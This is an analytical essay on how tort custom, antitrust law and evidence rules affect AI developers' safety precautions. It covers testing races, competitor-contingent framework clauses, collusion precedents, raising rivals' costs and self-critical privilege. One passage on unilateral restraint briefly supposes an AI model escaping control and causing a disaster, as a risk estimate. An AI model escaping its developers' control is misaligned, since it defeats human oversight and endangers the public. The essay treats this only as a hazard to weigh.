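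Suppose a court compares each developer with the industry's average number of days of outside testing, and each day below the average adds 100 to the damages a developer expects to pay. Five developers each test for ten days. If one of them cuts its testing to nine days, the average falls to 9.8, so that developer is only 0.8 days below average and expects to pay 80. In an industry of 100 developers, the same cut would leave it 0.99 days below average, and it would expect to pay 99. If launching a day earlier is worth 85, the cut is profitable only in the small industry.

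If the standard is the average across *n* firms, a cut by one firm lowers it by 1/*n* of that cut. The other four developers face the same calculation, and once all five have dropped a day of testing, none is below average, so none pays. Each then has as much reason to drop the ninth day as it had to drop the tenth. Testing can keep shrinking in this way without any agreement between developers.

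Hand's rule makes this less likely. Suppose the court gives equal weight to custom and to its own view that ten days is right. A developer that cuts a day alone now lowers the standard by a tenth of a day. It expects to pay 90 to gain 85, so it keeps the tenth day. All five would still profit if they cut a day together, because each would then expect to pay only 50. But each would need assurance that the others would do the same.

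One developer that never changes its testing time can also gradually move the rest. Suppose it always tests for five days, while four others start at ten days and then match the previous year's industry average. The four drop to 9 days, then to 8.2, and after three years they have closed about half the gap with the first developer. With 100 firms, that would take about 69 years. A developer that insisted on fifteen days would pull the others up just as quickly, and some firms might find that profitable.

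A jury is more likely to hear that three of the five developers run a test than to hear an industry average. Only those three could weaken the custom by dropping the test, and any one of them could end the majority by doing so. A developer also can't be sure how a future jury will describe the custom, as the tug owner found. This uncertainty may discourage a company from cutting a precaution in the hope of lowering the standard.

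In a small frontier industry, custom seems most likely to lag on precautions that delay a launch and mainly protect strangers. Customers won't pay much for these precautions, victims will have trouble suing, and a developer that cuts one also lowers the standard it is judged against. Custom is more likely to rise where a precaution is inexpensive and business customers can check it. Anthropic's commitment to try to match competitors' better safeguards has a similar limit, because it applies only if those safeguards cost about the same.

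So far there is little sign that custom is generally pushing safety up. SaferAI's grades suggest that developers had not generally copied one another's strongest promises, although their practices may have been more alike than their documents. If courts want custom to raise the standard for costly precautions, they will probably have to ask, as Hand did, whether the whole industry should be doing more.

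## Can firms lower the standard together?

When courts give custom only some weight, each of the five developers in the testing example has reason to cut its testing from ten days to nine only if the others will too. An agreement would assure each developer of that, but it could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't prohibit a company from independently deciding to cut its testing after seeing a rival do so.

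Developers might all test for nine days because they agreed to or because each settled on that number separately, and a jury that looks to custom would see the same practice either way. The government could sue over an agreement under antitrust law. Without an agreement, the main safeguard would be a court's power to find a whole industry careless, as Learned Hand did in *The T. J. Hooper*.

### The American carmakers

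In the 1960s, the federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce pollution. The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in 1969, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold the devices back. According to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, one of the devices fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The government claimed they could have fitted it a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

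It also alleged that executives had falsely said that putting new exhaust controls on all 1966 models was "technologically impossible", and had changed course only because companies outside the industry developed similar devices. The carmakers denied any wrongdoing.

The government and the carmakers settled the case after eight months of negotiation through a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without a trial. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, the judge noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1969). Several states and cities objected to the decree because they wanted a judgment or an admission of liability to support their own claims for triple damages. The carmakers said they would not settle on those terms, and the judge approved the decree without an admission.

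The decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California later narrowed the decree. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still prohibited agreements to delay devices or restrain each company's choice of installation dates, but it allowed joint research and expired after five years.

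People who had breathed the dirtier air got nothing from the antitrust suits that followed. Twenty-two states and other plaintiffs asked a court to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars. An appeals court dismissed the claims, in part because the plaintiffs had conceded that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense" (Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976)). According to a ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, they had also conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay. So the litigation never established whether the carmakers had held back a device.

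If AI developers agreed to weaken a safeguard and a hospital suffered a cyberattack as a result, antitrust law could end the agreement, but the hospital would probably need a negligence claim to recover its losses.

### The German carmakers

The European Commission had stronger evidence against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, because Daimler confessed. Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank lets the car use more fluid between refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies held frequent technical meetings where they agreed on tank sizes and exchanged commercially sensitive information, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021).

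The Commission found that the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains that the Commission cut all the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before treated collusion over technical development as a cartel. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the others. All three acknowledged taking part, according to the Commission's announcement in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

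The decision matters for AI because safety laws such as SB 53 leave developers a lot of room to do more than the minimum. If developers selling in Europe agreed not to go beyond a legal minimum, they could be running a cartel even if they all obeyed the safety law. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting its cartel, which gives each member of such a cartel a reason to report it first. That incentive is absent when companies drift to the same low standard separately, because they have no agreement to report.

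### The blood banks

The blood banks set a low standard together in public, while experts disagreed about the danger. On 4 January 1983, the federal Centers for Disease Control held a meeting on the risk of spreading AIDS through transfusions. No direct test for the virus existed yet. The agency's AIDS task force recommended asking donors whether they belonged to high-risk groups and using surrogate tests, which look for something common among people with a disease. One candidate was an antibody linked to hepatitis B. Blood bank representatives objected that the tests were unnecessary and the questions improper, and that both would cost too much and turn away too many donors.

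Nine days later, the American Red Cross, the American Association of Blood Banks and a council of community blood centres issued a joint statement. They called the evidence that transfusions spread AIDS "inconclusive". They recommended asking donors about symptoms but not sexual preference, and did not recommend surrogate tests. The three groups represented more than 98 per cent of the organisations collecting voluntary donations, according to Reed Smith's *Bad Blood* (2000), so there was hardly any blood bank outside them to show that a stricter standard was possible. But commercial plasma centres, which paid their donors, soon began asking direct questions and using surrogate tests.

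In May 1983, doctors at a Colorado hospital gave Susie Quintana plasma during surgery for a gunshot wound, and she contracted the AIDS virus. United Blood Services had collected the plasma in April, using procedures that its witnesses said met the joint statement and federal recommendations. The donor later said under oath that they would have answered yes to at least one of a set of direct questions.

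The trial judge told the jury that negligence meant falling below the industry's standard, and he barred two experts from testifying that the standard was deficient. The jurors also had to decide whether the stricter plasma centres belonged to the same industry as the blood bank, and they found for the blood bank.

In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Supreme Court of Colorado held that following a profession's standard creates only a presumption of reasonable care, and it ordered a new trial. A patient can rebut the presumption with expert evidence that the standard omits readily available precautions that offer substantially more protection. The court reasoned that if the standard were conclusive, a profession could set the limits of its own liability. But the jury has to accept the standard unless it is persuaded that the standard is deficient. At the retrial, the jury found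 the whole industry's 1983 standard deficient and awarded more than $6 million.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held the association itself liable. The director of the centre that had supplied the infected blood testified that the association's standards were "basically the Bible" there, and that the centre would have used a screening test if the association had recommended one. The jury assigned the association 30 per cent of the $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. One judge dissented, arguing that a body with such a regulatory role should be liable only if it acted in bad faith. The majority answered that the association represented its members' interests and was not accountable to the public.

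Other courts have divided on this point. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal ruled that the association owed no duty to a child who developed AIDS after a transfusion. A New York court reached the opposite conclusion, relying partly on *Snyder*.

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has much less control over its members than the blood banks' association had, because that association inspected and accredited its members. If developers jointly recommended a weak test, Colorado's approach would let an injured person challenge the test itself. But the injured person would need an expert who knew of a better test, and many of those experts work for the developers.

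### Promises that depend on competitors

Some safety frameworks let a developer lower its requirements in response to what competitors have done. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case where another company develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI published the framework, it said that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective" than the competitor's.

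Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, whether the company slows down depends on competitors, though the strength of particular safeguards does not. The company would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but it no longer promises to pause without one. Google DeepMind has said that whether it adopts its own framework's protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might fall outside that level if a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

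OpenAI's clause sets the strictest condition for use of these, because a competitor must already have acted. Anthropic's condition depends on an estimate of the company's lead, which outsiders would find hard to check.

These clauses also mean that a developer that relaxes a safeguard as its framework allows is still following the framework. Under a self-set standard, it would not be liable, and a similar clause in a framework that SB 53 covers might protect it from a penalty under that Act. A jury applying ordinary negligence could still find that relaxing the safeguard was careless.

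### How one relaxation can lead to another

Suppose developers A and B both score 10 on a scale of how protective their safeguards are. Each has a clause like OpenAI's that lets it relax its safeguards to one point above its competitor's score. If both can measure the scores accurately, neither can relax its safeguards. Even if B breaks its promises and falls to 6, A can drop only to 7. B can't use its own clause to go lower, because it is already less protective than A.

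But each developer knows its own safeguards much better than its competitor's. Suppose each underestimates the other by two points. B is at 10, but A thinks it is at 8 and relaxes to 9. B then thinks A is at 7 and relaxes to 8. A relaxes to 7, and B relaxes to 6. At every step, each company believed it was more careful than the other, and neither lied or made an agreement. The decline continues as long as the error is larger than the margin the clause requires.

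An outside evaluator with access to both companies could stop the decline by reducing the error to one point or less. A fixed minimum of 8 would stop it there. OpenAI's requirement to announce each change would also help, because B could show A that its estimate was wrong. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk might help less, since four small steps could each pass even if one step of the same total size would fail.

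Real safeguards are harder to compare than scores on a scale. One company may be better at blocking dangerous requests and another at preventing theft of its models, so both could sincerely claim to be more protective. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites METR's finding that developers' policies vary substantially and share no common threshold for dangerous capabilities.

If companies commit to delaying a dangerous model only when they have a lead, they may not delay even though none of them has weakened its framework. Suppose A and B will each delay only if they are at least three months ahead. If A is two months ahead, neither delays, even if both would accept a joint delay. Better information about who is ahead won't help if the race really is that close. Each company would need a reliable promise that the other would also delay, which would be an agreement between competitors.

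### Would acting alone help?

Developers defend these conditions by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, it gives up its influence without making the world safer. Anthropic warned in version 3.0 that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that falls behind may also lose the revenue and advanced models it needs for safety research, and governments may pay less attention to its advice.

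The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a criminal can get the same help from either of two models, strengthening the safeguards on one may achieve little while the other remains available. But if each company's model has a separate 1 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the combined risk is about 2 per cent, and one company can roughly halve it by stopping, even if its competitor continues. Stopping would achieve less if the competitor responded by taking more risk, or if the careful company would otherwise have discovered protections that everyone could use.

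A developer judging whether its own restraint would help profits from deciding that it wouldn't. If every developer decides this, all of them may continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. In court, a developer could argue that an attacker would have succeeded with a competitor's model anyway, so its own model didn't cause the harm. That would be hard to prove, and the blood banks' experience suggests that following industry practice may not be a sufficient defense.

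### Agreements to be safer

The obvious solution is for developers to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and said his company would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

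Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle to coordinating the pace of development than to admitting evaluators, because each company can admit evaluators without an agreement. If competitors agreed on when to train or release their models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. The companies could reply that they were preventing a disaster, but American courts have been sceptical of such arguments. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. It held that a group cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

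Some safety agreements are still legal. A shared method for testing models may improve products without limiting how many each company sells. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains that European law can also permit competitors to cooperate on sustainability when this benefits competition and isn't a cover for a cartel. But companies may not know in advance how an authority will judge their agreement, and a cautious lawyer may advise against even discussing it. Chrysler raised a similar concern in 1969, when it said the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

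A later dispute gave that complaint some support. In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to stricter emission limits than those the federal government was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then closed it in early 2020 without bringing a case. Companies can therefore be investigated even for promising to pollute less, though this investigation didn't stop the four from making their agreement.

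Developers have safer ways to coordinate. They can jointly ask legislators for binding rules, since American antitrust law generally protects genuine lobbying. They can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a proposed agreement before they carry it out. The carmakers' 1982 judgment similarly allowed any agreement that the department had approved in writing. Reviewing a pacing agreement would let the government examine whether the companies were delaying dangerous models or the safeguards for them. Approval would not bind foreign developers or guarantee that every American developer joined.

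### Is there evidence of collusion on AI safety?

There appears to be no public evidence that AI developers have agreed with each other to weaken their safeguards. xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each weakened different promises, which fits separate decisions better than a common plan. The German carmakers, by contrast, agreed on sizes for the same part.

The clauses about competitors are public and have other plausible purposes, so they don't show that an agreement exists. They could still make an informal understanding easier, since each company can read what would lead the others to relax their standards. The lack of evidence of an agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the German carmakers' collusion lasted more than five years and the European Commission learned of it from a participant.

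## Can leading firms raise the standard to burden their rivals?

A developer can also profit from a stricter standard, as long as meeting it costs its competitors more. Suppose the largest developer already pays outside experts to attack each new model for two weeks. If legislators or courts came to expect this test from every developer, the largest would spend nothing extra, while a small competitor would have to find and pay experts. A developer in this position has a reason to promise more, the opposite of what Justice Mitchell predicted.

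### How a cost can be profitable

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. An early study of it, Williamson's *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968), examined the *Pennington* case, which concerned a wage contract for the whole American coal industry. The small companies relied more on labour and the dominant ones more on machinery, so a higher wage for everyone hurt the small companies more.

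Salop and Scheffman (1983) turned the idea into a general model in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant firm sets the price, and many small firms sell as much as is profitable at that price. If the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more or take some of their customers. The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. It fails if customers would stop buying rather than pay more, because the price then can't rise.

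Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than cutting prices to ruin a competitor. A large firm that cuts its prices loses money straight away in the hope of profits later, but raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if every competitor stays in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

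Suppose a rule makes every developer spend 50 on safety, however much it sells. A leader sells 1,000 units and a rival sells 100, both before and after the rule.

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost per unit | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Change in profit if the price rises by 0.50 | +450 | 0 |
| Change in profit if the price doesn't move | −50 | −50 |

The leader gains if the price rises by more than 0.05, but it isn't obvious why the price would rise at all. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price depends on what it costs the small firms to supply one more unit, and a fixed cost of 50 doesn't change that. If the rival stays in business, it has no new reason to charge more, and the leader loses 50.

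A company can profit from raising fixed costs for itself and its rivals if the increase makes a competitor leave or stops one from entering, as Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*. To put illustrative numbers on their argument, suppose two identical companies each earn 100 before fixed costs of 60, so each keeps 40. Either would earn 225 before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. One of them then obtains a rule that raises fixed costs to 100 for both. Neither can make a profit while both stay, so one leaves and the survivor keeps 125. Hviid and Olczak expect the survivor to be the company that sought the rule, because its competitor will reason that it wouldn't have done so if it planned to leave. If the rule raised fixed costs only to 90, both companies would stay and each would keep 10 instead of 40.

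This version is more relevant to AI, because writing a framework and testing a model cost about the same no matter how many people use the model. Such requirements would help a leading firm mainly by driving a rival out of the market.

### Firms that wanted stricter rules

Companies in other industries have asked for stricter rules, apparently hoping to gain from them. Hviid and Olczak mention research on American brand-name drug makers, which lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage generic producers. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. An executive at Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon, though Maytag's rivalry with Whirlpool may have biased that view.

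The oil company Unocal went further in 1991, when it showed California's air regulator research on an inexpensive way to make cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. A cost owed on every gallon is the kind that pushes up prices. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of concealing its plans to get the standards it wanted, and in 2005 Unocal agreed to stop enforcing its patents on the petrol.

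Regulators often depend on companies for the science behind a rule. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, shows how companies can obtain stricter standards for their own products by choosing what information to provide. AI developers could do the same. A developer with excellent filters against biological weapons might publish more about that danger than about one it handles badly.

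Puller's main contribution is a model in which this motive opposes the ratchet effect. A regulator announces a standard, and firms decide how much to invest in lowering the cost of meeting it. The regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieved. A monopolist invests too little, because success brings a stricter standard. But a firm with competitors may welcome a stricter standard if it hurts them more than it hurts the firm itself.

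In Puller's simulation of two firms, the first firm's incentive to invest depended on how much higher the second firm's compliance costs were. When they were slightly higher, the first firm had almost no reason to invest more, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep the market competitive. When the gap was large, the first firm invested heavily, the regulator set a very strict standard, and the second firm left the market. When the gap was even larger, the regulator gave up regulating. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to his choice of equations and calls for empirical tests, which his paper doesn't include. If the results carry over to AI, a developer would have more reason to push for strict rules when a competitor's compliance costs are much higher than its own than when they are only slightly higher.

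A company may also do more than the law requires to keep regulation away. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that because campaigning for a law is costly, companies can deter a campaign by voluntarily making some of the changes it would demand. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when membership grew. AI developers could have adopted their early frameworks for the same reason. But a developer with this motive should oppose the laws it was trying to prevent, whereas one that wants to burden its rivals should support them.

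### Packing a vote

Companies can also bias a private body's standard in their favor. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and one of the association's panels had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit too. The proposal needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Steel producers and their sales agents filled the meeting with new members who had joined only to vote against it, and the proposal failed.

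A maker of plastic conduit sued under the Sherman Act. The steel producer argued that it was really trying to influence legislation, and that antitrust law generally protects such efforts. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a private association doesn't become a legislature because governments copy its code, and that companies with a financial interest had made the decision themselves. The steel producer was liable even though it had followed the association's rules.

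An AI developer may therefore lobby California for a law that will hurt its competitors, but it takes a greater legal risk if it helps vote the same requirement through an industry body. Suppose developers that keep their models on their own servers outvoted those that publish models for download, and adopted a test that only a company with its own servers could pass. The excluded developers would have a case much like the plastic conduit maker's.

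### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to regulate for a company's own benefit. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reports his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, to eliminate competition from startups and open-source models (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026).

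Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the original attack "perplexing". He said the company would prefer a single federal standard but had backed SB 53 because Congress was not acting. He also said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei stressed his agreement with Vice President Vance on using AI to help people (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

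Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a milder form of the complaint. He granted that SB 53 had thoughtful provisions for startups (Jacobs, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*), but warned that it risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (quoted in Project Liberty, 2025). His firm has an interest too. In a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, it said that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

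If leading developers were using regulation to exclude small ones, one would expect the leaders to support it. Their record is mixed.

| Bill | Supporters | Opponents and critics |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | No Big Tech company by mid-2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, many Big Tech companies |
| California's SB 53 (2025, law) | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Progress |
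| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic backed an opposing bill |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026, law) | Anthropic, OpenAI | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association |

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported SB 1047, although opponents called the bill a ploy by market leaders to protect themselves. Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly support SB 53 before it passed. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that OpenAI wrote to the governor that August, urging him not to adopt rules that might drive startups out of California. If SB 53 had been a good way to shut out startups, OpenAI and Google would have shared the benefit. They might have stayed quiet to avoid the bad publicity of asking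 for it, but that doesn't explain why a leading firm would argue against such rules.

The Illinois bills fit the charge somewhat better. SB 315 makes large developers hire independent auditors to check that they follow their own frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, while three trade groups opposed it (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*). But the two companies had another plausible reason to support it, since a company that operates in every state saves money if the states have the same rules. Industry lobbyists had been urging legislators to match the laws in California and New York and so create a "de facto" national standard, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

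The Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield some developers from liability for catastrophes. OpenAI supported it, while Anthropic backed an opposing bill (Munis, 2026). The protection covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). A benefit that only large developers can get may tilt competition as much as a burden that falls on small ones, although smaller models are also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

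### Would these laws hurt small developers?

SB 53 is poorly suited to burdening startups, because its $500 million revenue threshold exempts them from its main duties. If the rival in the first table were exempt, the leader would spend 50 alone and gain nothing. In 2024, a guest on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast, *SB 1047*, argued that a fixed computing threshold would gradually catch small companies as computing became cheaper. That objection is fair for a threshold based on computing alone, but SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that also exceed the revenue threshold.

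The costs also look small beside the cost of building a frontier model. There appears to be no public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer, but if compliance takes ten people at $500,000 each, it costs $5 million a year. That is 5 per cent of the $100 million in computing costs that SB 3444 uses to define a frontier model. It is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. The smaller company bears a larger burden relative to its revenue, but this would seldom drive it out of the market. Audits would add to the cost, and a rule that delayed a launch by a month could cost far more than the staff or the audits.

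Anthropic also can't use SB 53 to make a competitor copy its tests, because the competitor writes its own framework and can promise something cheaper. Companies that want to burden their rivals usually need a rule with specific content, as Unocal did. Anthropic's revisions to its framework also suggest that it isn't pursuing this strategy. A company hoping to turn its framework into everyone's legal duty would probably tighten it, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. This is only moderate evidence, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, and requiring those of everyone would add the least to its own costs.

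Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and modify, have a stronger complaint. Opponents of SB 1047 objected that it required developers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency, though open-source developers may have no control over what others do with their code (Tech Brew, 2024). Spending more money doesn't solve that problem, and an exemption for small companies doesn't help a large one that publishes its models. SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement. But requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model might also be a sensible precaution, so the burden on open-weight developers doesn't prove that anyone designed the rule to burden them.

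Negligence law could burden small developers more than these statutes do, because it has no revenue threshold. A jury might compare the precautions of a startup that SB 53 exempts with those customary at companies a hundred times its size. Leading firms could raise this standard without lobbying anyone, just by adopting an expensive precaution and publicising it. A startup could often truthfully answer that its model was less capable and needed less testing, but it would have to pay lawyers and experts to make that case.

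### Self-serving and still worth having

DuPont dominated the market for CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, until smaller manufacturers entered and prices fell. DuPont then spent more than $400 million on replacements and supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out. Its smaller rivals were far behind in developing alternatives. According to Puller, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme said that the difficult part of the negotiations concerned which companies would gain an edge. The treaty protected the ozone layer regardless of DuPont's motives.

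The first table shows that a rule can be worth having whether or not the leader profits from it. If the price rises by 0.50, customers pay 550 more in total. The leader gains 450 and the rival breaks even, so the overall loss is 100, which is what the two companies spend on safety. The rule is worth having if that spending prevents more than 100 of harm to third parties, even though the leader profits, but it is a bad rule if the spending prevents only 60, even if the leader sincerely believes in it. Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare counts only customers and companies, so it can make a safety rule look worse than it is.

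That calculation assumes the rival survives. If the rule drives it out, customers also lose a choice and the leader can raise its price further. Yandle warns in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* that consumer and environmental groups sometimes support such rules without knowing the industry well enough to see the damage to competition. AI safety groups could make the same mistake. Exempting small companies avoids much of this damage but makes sense only if their models are less dangerous.

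### Telling the motives apart

A company's public support for a rule is weak evidence of why it wants the rule. Companies may cut pollution voluntarily to head off tighter rules, to bring about tighter rules that hurt competitors, to avoid future liability, to prevent boycotts or to reduce inspections (Innes and Sam 2008). An AI developer could adopt an ambitious framework for any of these reasons.

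The amendments that companies ask for in private would be more informative than their public statements. A developer trying to burden its rivals would want lower thresholds and requirements that suit its own technology, and would resist letting competitors reach the same level of safety more cheaply. Clark's public support for thresholds counts against the charge, but legislators' records of the negotiations would be better evidence.

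Figures on compliance spending would show whether small developers pay much more per dollar of sales than large ones. Another sign of a serious burden would be some companies keeping their revenue or training runs just below the thresholds. Illinois's audit requirement, which takes effect in January 2027 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, will not provide a natural experiment, because developers generally sell the same models in every state, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

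Puller suggests looking for firms that face some rules they can influence and others they can't. For AI, one could compare the precautions a developer publicises with the ones it keeps confidential. A developer can't raise the standard for its rivals with a precaution that nobody else knows about. If it spent heavily on such precautions, it would probably have another reason, such as preventing accidents or avoiding liability for them.

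## Should safety frameworks and internal reviews be kept out of evidence?

If developers promise less because injured people can quote their promises in court, the simplest remedy is to bar those promises from evidence. American law already shields some safety documents this way. Shielding safety frameworks would bring back the first rule in the worked example, under which courts ignore promises. That rule preserved honest promises but also rewarded cheating.

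### Repairs after an accident

In *Fonda*, Justice Mitchell compared company rules with repairs after an accident. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now limits the use of such repairs as evidence in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that step to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The drafting committee wanted to avoid discouraging people from taking "steps in furtherance of added safety".

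If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the attack of July 2026, it couldn't prove carelessness by showing that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards. But a judge may admit evidence of those changes for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a disputed precaution was feasible. If an OpenAI engineer testified that tighter isolation had been impossible, Hugging Face could show the jury that OpenAI later built it.

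The rule doesn't exclude a safety framework that the developer wrote before the harm. A committee note from 1997, printed in the US Code (2010), explains that the exclusion doesn't apply to measures taken before the event that caused the injury. A safeguard added in August is therefore inadmissible in a suit over an attack in July but may be admissible in a suit over an attack in September.

Promises may need this protection as much as repairs do, or more. A company that leaves a known danger in place will look much worse after the next accident, so it has a strong reason to make the repair whatever the rules of evidence. A developer that deletes an ambitious promise faces no such pressure. But a repair makes people safer immediately, while a promise helps only if the company keeps it.

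Rule 407 also may not protect incident reviews. Courts disagree about what counts as a remedial measure, and several have held that investigating an accident is not one. A jury may then read a developer's frank account of what went wrong, even though it can't hear about the repair that followed.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Some courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets an organisation withhold a candid assessment of its own conduct. The privilege protects more than Rule 407 does, because the injured person's lawyers never see the document. It comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a 1970 malpractice case about the minutes of hospital staff meetings. The court reasoned that doctors would not honestly criticise their colleagues if patients could use the criticism in court. Most states now protect doctors' reviews of each other's work by statute, according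 to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

Companies have had less success keeping routine safety reviews out of evidence. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a Hawaiian cruise ship, slipped on the deck in December 1988 and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a fitting that stops mooring lines from chafing. The company gave him heavily edited excerpts from four meetings of the ship's safety committee and withheld the other minutes. A jury then found that the company had not been negligent.

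In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial and told the company to hand over the relevant minutes. Other courts had generally required a company claiming the privilege to show that it had critically examined itself, that the public had a strong interest in such information, and that disclosure would reduce the supply of it. The Ninth Circuit added that the company must have expected to keep the document confidential and have done so.

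The court doubted that disclosure would lead companies to conduct fewer routine reviews, for much the same reasons Winters gave about safety rules. Companies look for hazards to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. Carmakers kept testing their cars even after an internal memo comparing costs exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The minutes could also show whether the company knew about the leak, thought it dangerous and sent anyone to fix it.

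The court accepted that investigations after an accident are different, because the threat of a lawsuit is then real and people have more reason to hold back. It also thought it might be unfair to make a company give an opponent a damaging self-assessment that the government had forced it to write. The cruise company had reviewed its ship voluntarily, so an AI developer that assesses catastrophic risks because SB 53 requires it would have a better argument for withholding its assessment.

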